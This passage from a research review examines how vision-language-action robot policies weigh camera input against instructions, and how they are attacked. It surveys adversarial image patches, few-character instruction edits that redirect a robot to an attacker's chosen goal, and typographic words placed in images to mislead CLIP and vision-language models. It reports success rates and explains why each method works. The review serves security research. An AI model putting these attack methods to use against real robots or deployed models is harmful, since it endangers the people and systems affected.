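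Zhang and colleagues then studied how the instruction affects movement in π0.5. It can do so directly or through the image, where it helps the policy locate the named object. They swapped the target with another object and blocked each route in turn. With both routes open, the gripper closed on the moved target in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image cut this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy was therefore using the camera to find the object, but it usually followed the remembered location instead. With every object in its usual place, blocking the direct route made no practical difference, and π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes, so a test on familiar scenes alone would have missed the conflict between camera and memory.

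These results agree with the blank-instruction tests for OpenVLA-OFT, which doesn't need text, and π0, which does. They agree less well for π0.5, which completed half of its tasks without an instruction but usually followed the instruction when it had one. π0.5 may be able to select a familiar movement from either the camera or the instruction, in which case a test that removes one of them would understate its reliance on both.

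LIBERO-CF also doesn't always distinguish the two shortcuts. The Object suite puts its targets in only two places, so a policy that goes to the remembered place of a newly requested object may find the scene's original target there and pick it up. LIBERO-CF would count this as completing the original task, even though the policy used the instruction to choose where to go.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found that instructions and vision played different roles in guiding the robot. They ran 381 trials of π0.5, most of them with scenes or instructions changed so that the familiar movement no longer worked. In 69% of the trials, the robot still followed a familiar movement, either from the original task or from another one in its training. GR00T N1.7 did so in 73%. Vision still adjusted the movement, since π0.5 followed a target that had shifted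 by 10 cm. But when the researchers both swapped and shifted the objects, π0.5 tracked whichever object was now near the remembered place in all nine trials.

The camera's influence depends on how far the target has been moved. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 reached every target they moved less than 20 cm from its usual place in the Goal scene, but only 24% of those they moved more than 30 cm.

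### What decides which channel dominates

The same policy can follow the instruction in one scene and ignore it in another, so dominance is not a fixed property of an architecture. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for a different task. It completed the instructed task in 97% of trials where only the instruction identified the task, and in 0% where the layout did. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% in the first and 0% in the second. Where the layout identified the task, π0.5 followed the new instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither task in 42%.

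Part of the variation comes from the vision-language model underlying the policy. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on two Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, then paired each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction, but a version built on PaliGemma, the model inside π0, often did. In Zhang and colleagues' test, however, SmolVLA followed the scene in most episodes, so we can't predict from a policy's name alone whether it will follow the camera or the instruction.

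Training data also affect how far a policy depends on the camera. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes, and paired these demonstrations during training. This raised π0.5's success from 36% to 59% when objects swapped places. On a real arm with a fixed number of demonstrations, the same approach raised success at unfamiliar positions from 3 to 35 of 40 trials. Fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. After Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a single task, its success with the target moved fell from 93.3% to 34.7%, while its score on the standard arrangements stayed at 100%.

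Even a setting outside the model can change how well a policy uses the camera. Policies plan several movements at a time, and developers choose how many the robot carries out before it checks the camera again. When Ide and colleagues cut this number from 50 to 10 for π0.5, its success rate with moved targets rose from 40.2% to 89.5%.

For an attacker, the most important result may be the effect of irrelevant text. Ide and colleagues added two ordinary words to the Object instructions without changing the task. SmolVLA's success rate fell by 31.8 points, and the success rate of a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data fell by 76.0. With 32 such words, both versions almost always failed, while π0.5 lost 16.4 points and five other policies changed by at most 5.8. A policy may therefore pay little attention to which object an instruction names and still fail because of extra words. Ide and colleagues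 did not search for damaging words, so these figures are not worst-case results.

The evidence covers about twenty policies, nearly all fine-tuned on LIBERO and tested in simulation. Studies have directly tested OpenVLA-OFT, the π0 family up to π0.5, X-VLA, SmolVLA, TurboVLA, GR00T N1.7 and the Qwen3-VL policy with blank or swapped instructions. None of these studies tested π0.7, a newer and larger system that, according to Gerigk and colleagues, uses broader training data to improve generalisation. They also did not test the general-purpose models that now control robots. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports that a model trained only on LIBERO reached 97.0% on Object but 61.4% on Goal. The lower Goal score could mean that the model neglects the instruction, but 19% of the Goal episodes ended because it ran out of context, the amount of input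 it can handle at once. Only a test with blank or swapped instructions could show whether such a model follows the camera or the instruction.

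## Attacks on robot policies through the camera and through the instruction

If a policy's reliance on an input predicts how easily it can be attacked through that input, camera attacks should work best on policies that follow the scene, and instruction attacks on policies that follow the text. Researchers have attacked robot policies on LIBERO through both inputs, sometimes using the same policies and task suites for which others measured reliance. The camera attacks came first and mostly use adversarial patches.

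### How a patch disturbs a policy

A patch in view of the camera appears in every image the policy receives, so it can influence every movement of a task. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, designed patches for OpenVLA, the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA outputs each movement as seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each position and rotation value into 256 steps and picks one, much as a classifier picks a label. An attack that only makes it pick a wrong step may achieve little, because neighbouring steps produce almost the same movement.

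Wang and colleagues therefore built attacks around the physical size of the error. One pushes the chosen numbers toward the far end of their range, another turns the arm away from its correct direction of travel, and a third steers the numbers to a value the attacker has picked. All three need white-box access to a model, though not always to the one under attack. The researchers placed the patches where they did not cover the robot or any object and ran 500 trials per suite. The table gives the percentage of trials that failed. "Simulated" and "real" describe the recordings used to make the patch; all tests took place in simulation.

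| Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Random noise | 28.8 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 28.3 |
| Largest error, simulated | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong direction, simulated | 96.2 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 89.7 |
| Largest error, real | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong direction, real | 95.6 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 72.8 | 70.7 |

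A patch of random noise raised failures by only about 5 points, so the damage came from the optimisation rather than from an unfamiliar object in view. When the patch was made from simulated recordings, maximising physical error made little difference, since a plain wrong-label attack also caused failure in more than 99% of trials. It mattered more when the researchers made the patch with the original OpenVLA and real recordings, then used it against versions fine-tuned on LIBERO. On LIBERO's Object tasks, when the attack targeted only one position value, the largest-error patch caused 98.8% of trials to fail, compared with 60.8% for the wrong-label patch.

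In the steering attack, Wang and colleagues set the target value to zero, which holds the arm still along one axis, and counted failed tasks. With patches made from simulated recordings, freezing one direction of travel made nearly every trial fail. Freezing one of the rotations, which many tasks hardly need, made 67.6% fail. The attacker controls part of each movement but not where the object ends up. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects with a real arm and a single webcam, a largest-error patch succeeded over 43% of the time.

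### Patches that need less access

Later work reduced what the attacker has to know. The attack in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) uses only the weights of the policy's encoders, and needs no access to the language backbone or knowledge of the robot arm. The patch disrupts the visual embeddings, the vectors that the encoder produces from the image. It changes how closely those vectors match the vectors for the words of the instruction, and pushes them away from the vectors that the same scene would produce without the patch.

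Xu and colleagues added the second effect because some policies connect words and images poorly. Disrupting the match between image and words may do little to a policy that ignores the words, but corrupting the image still removes information the policy needs to move. They report large increases in failure for several recent policies on LIBERO, with OpenVLA the least robust.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, also drop the need for the victim's weights. Their attacker has gradients from one substitute model and makes a single patch to use against policies it has never seen. Whether this works depends on how similarly the two models represent images. Suppose that the victim's features are approximately a linear function $A$ of the substitute's features. If the patch moves the substitute's features by $\Delta z$, it moves the victim's features by $\Delta g$, where

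$$\|\Delta g\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any direction, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the patch can change the part of the victim's features that the linear function doesn't capture. A large shift in the substitute therefore guarantees a shift in the victim if $A$ doesn't flatten any direction and $\varepsilon$ is small. In Lu and colleagues' measurements, a linear function explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features. This makes transfer plausible, but the unexplained 35% or so is large enough that the guarantee may be weak in practice. They still report that their patch transfers across models, tasks and camera positions, both in simulation and on physical robots.

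Like the early attacks by Wang and colleagues, both patches are designed only to make the robot fail. None of the three studies attacked the instruction for comparison, so they show that the camera can be attacked but not that it is more vulnerable than the instruction.

### Both channels of OpenVLA

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked the same model, an OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO, through both the camera and the instruction. Their collection of attacks, VLA-Fool, includes a patch fixed to the robot's arm and another that imitates a small object in the scene. The table shows failure rates, in percent, for some of the attacks.

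| Attack | Channel | Access | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the arm | Camera | White-box | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Object-like patch | Camera | White-box | 64.0 | 66.8 | 77.8 | 94.6 | 75.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Camera | Black-box | 76.2 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 84.9 |
| Gaussian noise | Camera | Black-box | 21.4 | 86.7 | 19.1 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
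| Optimised text | Instruction | White-box | 73.8 | 80.0 | 88.1 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Random strings | Instruction | Black-box | 69.1 | 76.7 | 100 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Misleading opening | Instruction | Black-box | 23.8 | 63.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 40.5 |

Whether the camera or the instruction is more vulnerable depends on what the attacker can access. The most damaging attack used the camera, but it required attaching a patch to the robot. An attacker who could only leave an object on the table did slightly worse than one who could change the text. Among attacks made without access to the model, the best on the camera and the best on the instruction were almost equal, at 84.9% and 82.3%.

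These rates include failures that would have happened anyway, and Yan and colleagues give no figures for runs without an attack. The average failure rate of 23.5% that Wang and colleagues measured for OpenVLA can serve as a rough baseline. If the attacks never made a failing run succeed, random strings caused failure in about 77% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and the object-like patch in about 68%. Some attacks had no apparent effect against this baseline. Gaussian noise, for example, left a failure rate of 19.1% on Goal, where Wang and colleagues recorded 20.8% without an attack. The baseline is least reliable for the Long suite, because Yan and colleagues stopped every run after 200 steps, which could have cut off slow runs that would have succeeded.

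The samples are also small. Yan and colleagues state that they ran each task five times, which gives 50 trials for a suite of ten tasks. With 200 trials in all, an average near 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the differences between 75.4%, 79.2% and 82.3% could easily be due to chance. Even the number of trials is uncertain, because 50 trials should make every rate a multiple of 2%, and most are not. For example, the 73.81% for optimised text on Spatial matches 31 failures in 42 trials, and the rates for the object-like patch fit 500 trials per suite. The rows may therefore be based on very different numbers of trials.

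Failure counts are also harder to interpret for attacks on the instruction, because some of VLA-Fool's text attacks change its meaning by swapping a colour or adding a negation. A robot that correctly followed the new wording would not do the original task, so the benchmark would record a failure. This problem applies less to random strings, which mostly add irrelevant text. The failures they caused are consistent with Ide and colleagues' finding that SmolVLA often failed when an instruction contained a few irrelevant words.

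Yan and colleagues also altered both channels together, which produced average failure rates of 95.6–100%. Since the arm patch alone already reached 100%, this does not show how much an attacker gains from the second channel. They also did not measure how much their model relied on each channel. The tests with blank and swapped instructions used OpenVLA-OFT, which produces actions differently, so those results may not apply to the older model that Yan and colleagues attacked.

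### Sending the robot somewhere else

An attacker may want the robot to do something specific. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jones and colleagues had used added text to make OpenVLA produce a chosen movement and keep producing it as the images changed. But repeating one movement does not complete a task. To put a bowl on a plate, the robot has to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release, and each movement changes the next camera image.

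Puthumanaillam and colleagues aim to control the final result. Their attacker edits the instruction once, before the robot starts, and can change nothing else. The edited text may differ from the original by at most 12 characters, must still read as the original command, and may not mention the attacker's goal or tell the robot to disregard anything. An attack succeeds only if the robot achieves the attacker's goal and fails the original task. The attacker can test edits on the policy beforehand but does not need its weights.

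They tested nine policies on LIBERO and measured attack success over "attackable" episodes, in which the policy completes the original task when given the normal instruction and the attacker's task when asked for it directly. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of these episodes for seven of the nine policies, including π0.5 (97.5%), SmolVLA (94.7%) and OpenVLA-OFT (93.9%). It succeeded in 88.6% for Octo and 82.8% for VLA-0. Successful edits changed an average of 2.4 to 5.4 characters, depending on the policy.

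A short derivation shows when such an edit is certain to work. At each step $k$ of the run, compare the movement that the edited instruction produces with the movement that a direct request for the attacker's task would produce from the same position. Call the difference $\epsilon_k$. After $K$ steps, the distance between the actual state of the scene and the state that the direct request would have reached is at most

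$$L\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\alpha^{K-1-k}\,\epsilon_k$$

where $L$ is how strongly a change in movement can change the scene, and $\alpha$ is how much a gap between two runs can grow in one step. If this total is small enough, the object ends up where the attacker wants it. When $\alpha$ is above 1, early differences count most. With $\alpha = 1.1$ and 20 steps, a difference at the first step has about six times the weight of one at the last. The bound assumes that small changes have small effects, which may not hold at the moment when a gripper touches an object, as the researchers acknowledge.

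The derivation also explains why an attacker has to test edits on the moving robot: the differences that matter arise in the situations that the edited instruction brings about. On the Goal suite with π0.5, edits tested only on previously recorded images succeeded 54.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method. Random edits within the same limits succeeded 11.7% of the time. Ordinary sensitivity is therefore much lower than worst-case sensitivity, and a defender who tried a handful of random typing errors would think the instruction fairly safe.

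Puthumanaillam and colleagues also traced how one edit worked inside π0.5. They restored the model's activations to their normal values for one piece of the instruction at a time. Restoring the piece that named the destination removed the movement the attack had caused, while restoring ordinary words such as the verb had little effect. In this example, the edit seems to have worked by changing the destination the policy took from the text. An edit can work this way only if the policy uses the text to choose a destination.

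### How much the redirection rates show

In simulation, the researchers searched for each edit and then tested it in the same episode, with the same starting arrangement and random seed. The success rates therefore show that a working edit exists for almost every attackable episode, but not that one edit would work every time a user gave that instruction. The tests on a real arm are more demanding because the researchers ran 15 trials per condition and shifted the objects by up to about 3 cm between trials. They fine-tuned π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 on 20 tabletop tasks and searched for the edits on the arm itself. All three policies performed the tasks reliably with normal instructions, but their success collapsed with the edited ones.

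How many queries the attack needs is less clear. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report an average of 41.6 queries to the policy for each success with π0.5 on Goal, and state that this includes all the preliminary runs. But π0.5 carried out five movements per query in their tests, so two preliminary runs of 100 movements each would use 40 queries before the attacker had compared any edits. The true number is probably much higher, although it could still be practical for someone with their own copy of the policy.

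Anyone who can change a few characters of the instruction can usually replace all of it, and in this study direct requests for the attacker's task worked in 69–95% of cases, depending on the policy. A small edit is therefore useful mainly when a person or a program checks the text before the robot acts. The researchers used automatic rules and a language model to decide whether an edited instruction still read as the original command, so we don't know how many users would notice the change. Correcting the text before it reaches the policy can undo many of the edits.

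### Attack success beside reliance, suite by suite

Puthumanaillam and colleagues report results for each LIBERO suite, so we can compare their figures for OpenVLA-OFT with those of Fang and colleagues, who tested the same policy with a blank instruction and with new instructions. The two papers used different episodes and measures. The last suite column is Long, and LIBERO-CF, the benchmark of new instructions, has no counterpart to Goal. All figures are percentages.

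| OpenVLA-OFT result | Study | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original task done with a blank instruction | Fang and colleagues | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| New task done when asked directly | Fang and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |
| Attacker's task done when asked directly | Puthumanaillam and colleagues | 95.9 | 97.2 | 95.1 | 91.0 |
| Attack success with an edited instruction | Puthumanaillam and colleagues | 94.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |

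The policy's success rate without an instruction varies by 88 points across the suites, from almost perfect on Object to one task in ten on Goal. The attack's success rate varies by only 3.3 points and is highest on Object, where the policy needs the instruction least. Taken at face value, these figures would undermine both claims. An attacker could control the robot through the text just as easily where the policy does not need it as where it does, so measuring reliance on the instruction would not predict where attacks on it succeed. A defender who left the instruction unprotected on the Object tasks because the policy could do them without it would have made a serious mistake.

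But the results in the two middle rows contradict each other. On the Object suite, one study found that OpenVLA-OFT almost always performs a different task when instructed to, and the other found that it never does. In LIBERO-CF's Object suite, the policy carried out the scene's original task in 97.6% of trials in which the instruction specified a different one.

The top row doesn't show which study is right, because a policy that can succeed without the text may still follow it, as π0.5 perhaps does. For Object, other experiments agree with Fang and colleagues' findings. In swapped-instruction tests by Zhang and colleagues, Xie and Alanwar, and Fei and colleagues, the policy almost never followed the instruction when the layout matched a different task.

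### Possible explanations for the conflict

Puthumanaillam and colleagues filtered episodes only for the attack. Their formula for the 97.2% includes every selected pair of episode and target in the total, even pairs in which the direct request failed, so discarding episodes in which the policy disobeyed can't account for that figure.

They may instead have chosen easier targets. They picked each target before searching for an edit, and a target qualified if the scene contained the necessary objects and the simulator could check the outcome. They do not list the targets for each suite. Fang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that the policy had rarely or never seen in those scenes, which would lower their success rates. But difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the results on the Object suite. In LIBERO-CF, the policy touched the original object in 99.6% of trials and the requested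 one in only 2.0%, so most failures did not come from mishandling an unfamiliar object.

The 97.2% counts episodes in which the robot reached the attacker's goal, whether or not it also completed the original task. A policy that ignored the request could therefore score highly on targets that the original task also satisfied. Puthumanaillam and colleagues say they generally avoided such targets but allowed exceptions. These targets would not explain the attack's reported success in 95.0% of attackable episodes on Object, because an attack succeeds only if the original task fails.

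That result is hard to accept if the policy ignores direct requests. The search favours edits to the instruction that make the robot move as it does when asked directly for the other object. If the robot responds to that request by doing the original task, the search will favour edits that keep it doing the original task. A slight misspelling of the original instruction would then have to redirect the robot when a plain request for the other object could not. Strange strings can have effects that ordinary text lacks, but this search did not select for those effects.

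The two studies could also have used different versions of OpenVLA-OFT. Both report using publicly released weights fine-tuned on LIBERO, and Fang and colleagues specify the version trained on all four suites together. Training on a mixture of scenes did not fix the problem in Xie and Alanwar's experiment. The weights may still differ, but the difference would have to be large.

### Identical results for different policies

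The success rates reported without an attack raise a separate doubt. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that π0.5 completed 96.8%, 98.8%, 95.8% and 85.2% of the original tasks on Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Fang and colleagues give exactly these rates for π0, an older policy, and give 98.8%, 98.2%, 98.0% and 92.4% for π0.5. The two papers also report identical rates for OpenVLA-OFT on all four suites. The redirection study's rates for the original OpenVLA equal 100% minus the failure rates that Wang and colleagues reported two years earlier.

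Separate sets of trials would be very unlikely to agree so closely. The most likely explanation is that the numbers in these papers were copied from published results for each policy, and that someone entered the π0 results under π0.5. Reusing published baselines is common and often harmless, but it matters here because Puthumanaillam and colleagues define this rate as the policy's success in the episodes they evaluated, and count an episode as attackable only if the policy succeeds in it. If the rates came from elsewhere, readers can't use them to work out how many episodes the attack results cover. The attack results also contain a smaller mismatch, with success for π0.5 on Goal given as 97.9% in the breakdown by suite but 95.1% in the tests of search methods and defences.

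None of this shows that the attack results are wrong. The possibly copied rates concern the policies' ordinary performance, and the paper lists π0.5's own weights among the models it used. But the possible copying makes the study harder to trust where it conflicts with four others.

The size of the effect on Object depends on which study's figure for direct requests is right. If the redirection study's is right, at least 95.6% of the episodes would be attackable, and the attack would succeed in about 91% of all episodes. If LIBERO-CF's figure of 0.0% is right, no episode would be attackable and there would be no attack success rate to report. On Spatial, LIBERO-CF's figure of 1.1% would mean that about one episode in a hundred is attackable. The nearly constant attack success rate across suites could then reflect a few unusual episodes in which the policy happened to obey the text.

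Goal is the exception because all of its tasks share one scene, so another trained task can serve as the attacker's target. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, OpenVLA-OFT nearly always followed swapped instructions in scenes of this kind. This makes the redirection study's 95.1% for direct requests on Goal believable, along with the premise of its attack there. But Goal is also where OpenVLA-OFT depends most on the instruction, so the best-supported part of the redirection evidence is an attack through a channel the policy needs, as the concentration claim predicts. The more surprising result, that the same attack works where the policy ignores the instruction, still needs a simple check, which could be done by asking the released OpenVLA-OFT for a different grocery item in the Object scenes and recording which item ends up in the basket.

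## Written words in images as an attack on vision-language models

The redirection attacks on robots altered typed text, but words can also reach a model through its camera, on a label, sign or screen. In a typographic attack, the attacker places written words in an image to change how a model interprets it. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights and sometimes needs only a pen. These attacks also expose a weakness in measurements of how much a model relies on each modality, because the words are language but arrive as pixels.

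### How CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod

Researchers first demonstrated the attack in early 2021 on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit CLIP's developer, Alec Radford, with noticing that it was learning to read and suggesting the attack. OpenAI's announcement of their study, *multimodal neurons*, describes units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. One unit responded to piggy banks and to dollar signs, and the researchers could use dollar signs to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. In the best-known example, which The Decoder reported, CLIP identified an apple labeled with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

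CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. To classify an image $I$, it encodes each candidate label $T$ and picks the label with the highest cosine similarity:

$$s(I,T) = \frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(T)\|}$$

CLIP encodes the whole image as a single vector $f(I)$, so the apple and the note both contribute to it. OpenAI found that concepts in CLIP combine almost linearly, so we can write roughly $f(I) = a\,u_{\text{apple}} + b\,u_{\text{iPod}}$, where the two $u$ are the unit vectors of the labels. The apple's score minus the iPod's is then proportional to $(a-b)(1-u_{\text{apple}}\cdot u_{\text{iPod}})$, so "iPod" wins whenever $b$ exceeds $a$, even though the vector still contains evidence for the apple.

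*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this imbalance with the Stroop task, a psychology test that prints colour words in ink of a different colour. On 90 such images, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink colour only about 20% of the time. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same kind, scored 100% on words and 5–6% on ink colours. When the researchers scrambled the letters into nonsense, CLIP identified the ink colour about 78% of the time. The ink was as visible as before, so the word's meaning must have caused most of the errors.

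Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced the effect to particular attention heads. They printed false labels on photographs and trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the printed word from each layer of several CLIP models. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the layers. By the last layer, the classifiers recovered the word more than 99% of the time. The researchers then looked for heads that attended strongly to the printed area and switched off those whose removal improved accuracy, at most 10.1% of all heads. Accuracy on the images used for this selection rose by more than 20 percentage points in every model, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than 1 point. In a separate test, gradually turning the same heads' attention away from the image reduced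 the false label's influence, which shows that these heads help to cause the error.

### Handwritten notes and models that answer questions

A vision-language model that writes answers usually passes many image vectors to its language model instead of one, which might help it tell an object from a label beside it. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues tested this in *SCAM* (2025) with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They made a clean copy of each photograph by painting over the word. The models had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would score 50%.

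| Model | Word painted over (%) | Word visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP encoder ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
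| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

All three LLaVA models use the encoder in the first row, which followed the word about twice as often as the object. The 34B version still got 85% right, so the encoder must pass on enough information to identify the object, and the larger language model makes better use of it. Size does not reliably predict accuracy across model families, however, since the 90B Llama model did worse than the 34B LLaVA.

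Replacing the encoder did not make the model more resistant to the attack. Westerhoff and colleagues rebuilt an older 7B LLaVA model around an encoder that, on its own, scored 74.8% on the attacked photographs. The original model lost 42 points to the notes, and the rebuilt one lost 44 from a lower starting point. The researchers tried only one small language model and did not tune the training, so a better-integrated encoder might still help.

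Among 99 encoders tested alone, the notes lowered accuracy by 26 points on average. Training data made a large difference, with ten encoders of the same design scoring between 68.4% and 91.8% depending on the data used. A few weak encoders lost no accuracy. One scored 89.2% with the word painted over and 90.8% with it visible, probably because it had never learned to recognize written words.

Researchers have also looked for the attention heads that read text in images in models that generate written answers. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) identifies "OCR heads" and describes them as functionally distinct from the heads that retrieve information from a long input, but *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) finds that the two groups overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. If so, switching off the OCR heads could also damage a model's ability to copy from typed text.

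### Which words succeed

The words in SCAM are unrelated to the objects, and better-chosen words reduce accuracy much more. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) compared SCAM with a benchmark in which a vision-language model wrote misleading text to suit each image. GPT-4.1-mini seemed almost immune on SCAM's photographs, where it answered correctly in 99.1% of cases, but it scored only 54.8% on the tailored attacks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.7% and 17.1%. The tailored questions may be harder in themselves, but when the researchers' defence replaced suspicious words with irrelevant ones, accuracy rose to 76.7% for GPT-4.1-mini and 63.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The words therefore caused at least 22 points of GPT-4.1-mini's loss and 46 points of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

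Lu and colleagues also edited the false text in 600 attacked images to find out which of its properties mattered. Two models averaged 57% accuracy on the attacked images and 89% on clean ones. Changing the text's appearance, such as by blurring or tilting it, raised accuracy to 65%, while changing its meaning raised it to 87%. This comparison is somewhat biased towards meaning, because the changes in appearance were mild and two of the five changes in "meaning" removed the text altogether. A second experiment, on 1,810 images, made a fairer comparison because every version contained a real word. Words that could serve as an answer had the most influence, while words irrelevant to the question left accuracy close to that on clean images, whether or not they fitted the scene.

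### Typed text against pictures

Researchers usually measure a preference for text by typing a false statement next to an image. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, did this with ten models and warned them that the text might be wrong. They first recorded each model's answer from the image alone and from the text alone. Where the two differed, they counted which one the model gave when it had both:

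$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{txt}}$ and $p_{\text{img}}$ are the shares of answers that matched the text and the image, respectively. On questions about everyday photographs, this text preference ratio ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet to 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, with GPT-4o at 27%. Deng and colleagues call the pattern "blind faith in text". The ratio also varied by task. When the models had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and falsified page code, it was 0.8% for GPT-4o and 59% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

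The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so it can understate the damage. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of 29% on the everyday photographs, yet its accuracy fell from 86% to 51%. Following the text in 29% of cases could not fully explain a 35-point drop, so some of the new errors probably matched neither the image nor the text.

Later work on stronger models does not find a general preference for text. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) paired images with conflicting text, then degraded each in turn. On questions about charts, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash shifted away from a degraded image more than from degraded text. On arithmetic problems, GPT-5.6-Luna shifted away from degraded text more than from a degraded image.

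### Where the words enter and what they say

Tests with typed text change both the kind of content and how it enters the model. A typographic attack separates the two because its content is language but it enters the model as an image. The LLaVA-NeXT models that Deng and colleagues tested are the same as the LLaVA 1.6 models in SCAM, and both studies tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so their results can be compared for five models.

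| Model | Text preference ratio with false typed text (%) | Accuracy lost to a handwritten note (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 85.5 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 74.4 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 67.6 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 2.7 |

The two orderings nearly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean identical orders. Five models are too few to establish a rule, three of them belong to one family, and the two studies may have used slightly different releases. More capable models may also do better on both tests. Still, in this sample, a preference for typed text predicted fairly well which models a note in the picture would fool.

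The middle column was a poor guide to where the attack would enter. A defender who took it as a measure of the dominant channel would conclude that the first four models depend mainly on text, and might filter the text box. The note would get past that filter because it arrives through the camera. A researcher could make the opposite mistake by blanking out the image to measure reliance on vision. This removes the written words along with the objects, so the test counts answers that the model got by reading as reliance on vision.

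Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, compared the routes by giving models that process video the same wrong answer, either as typed text or as words on the screen. The table shows how often each model gave that answer, in percent, on visual questions about objects from MMA-Bench and on WorldSense, a multiple-choice benchmark.

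| Model | Objects, typed | Objects, on screen | Multiple choice, typed | Multiple choice, on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 58.7 | 50.3 | 76.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.9 | 5.8 | 36.6 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8 | 2.6 | 53.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8 | 1.5 | 46.6 | 41.0 |

Without an attack, the models gave the attacker's answer to almost none of the object questions and to 10–18% of the multiple-choice ones. In five of the eight comparisons, the attack worked more often with the words on the screen than in the text box. Typed text was more effective against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but even if it were blocked completely, the on-screen attack would still work 50–73% of the time.

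Whether these attacks support the concentration claim depends on how a researcher defines a channel. If a channel is a route into the model, as it must be for a defender deciding where to put a filter, a model can favour typed text and still be easy to attack through images. If a channel is a type of content, such as words, the attack uses the channel that the model already favours, largely as the claim predicts.

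The same words can affect a model differently depending on whether they are typed or shown as an image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* also tested models with a single passage that contradicted what they had learned in training, given either as typed text or as a picture of the text. GPT-4o followed the passage about 10 points more often when it was a picture on one dataset, and about 15 points more often when it was typed on the other.

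Words in a camera image can also compete with a robot's instructions. Chen and Ghadiyaram had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B choose one of the ten LIBERO Goal tasks from two camera images and a spoken instruction, without moving a robot. Adding a second, false spoken instruction led it to choose the attacker's task in 50 of 200 trials. When the same false instruction also appeared as text in a camera image, the number rose to 140.

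### When the picture wins

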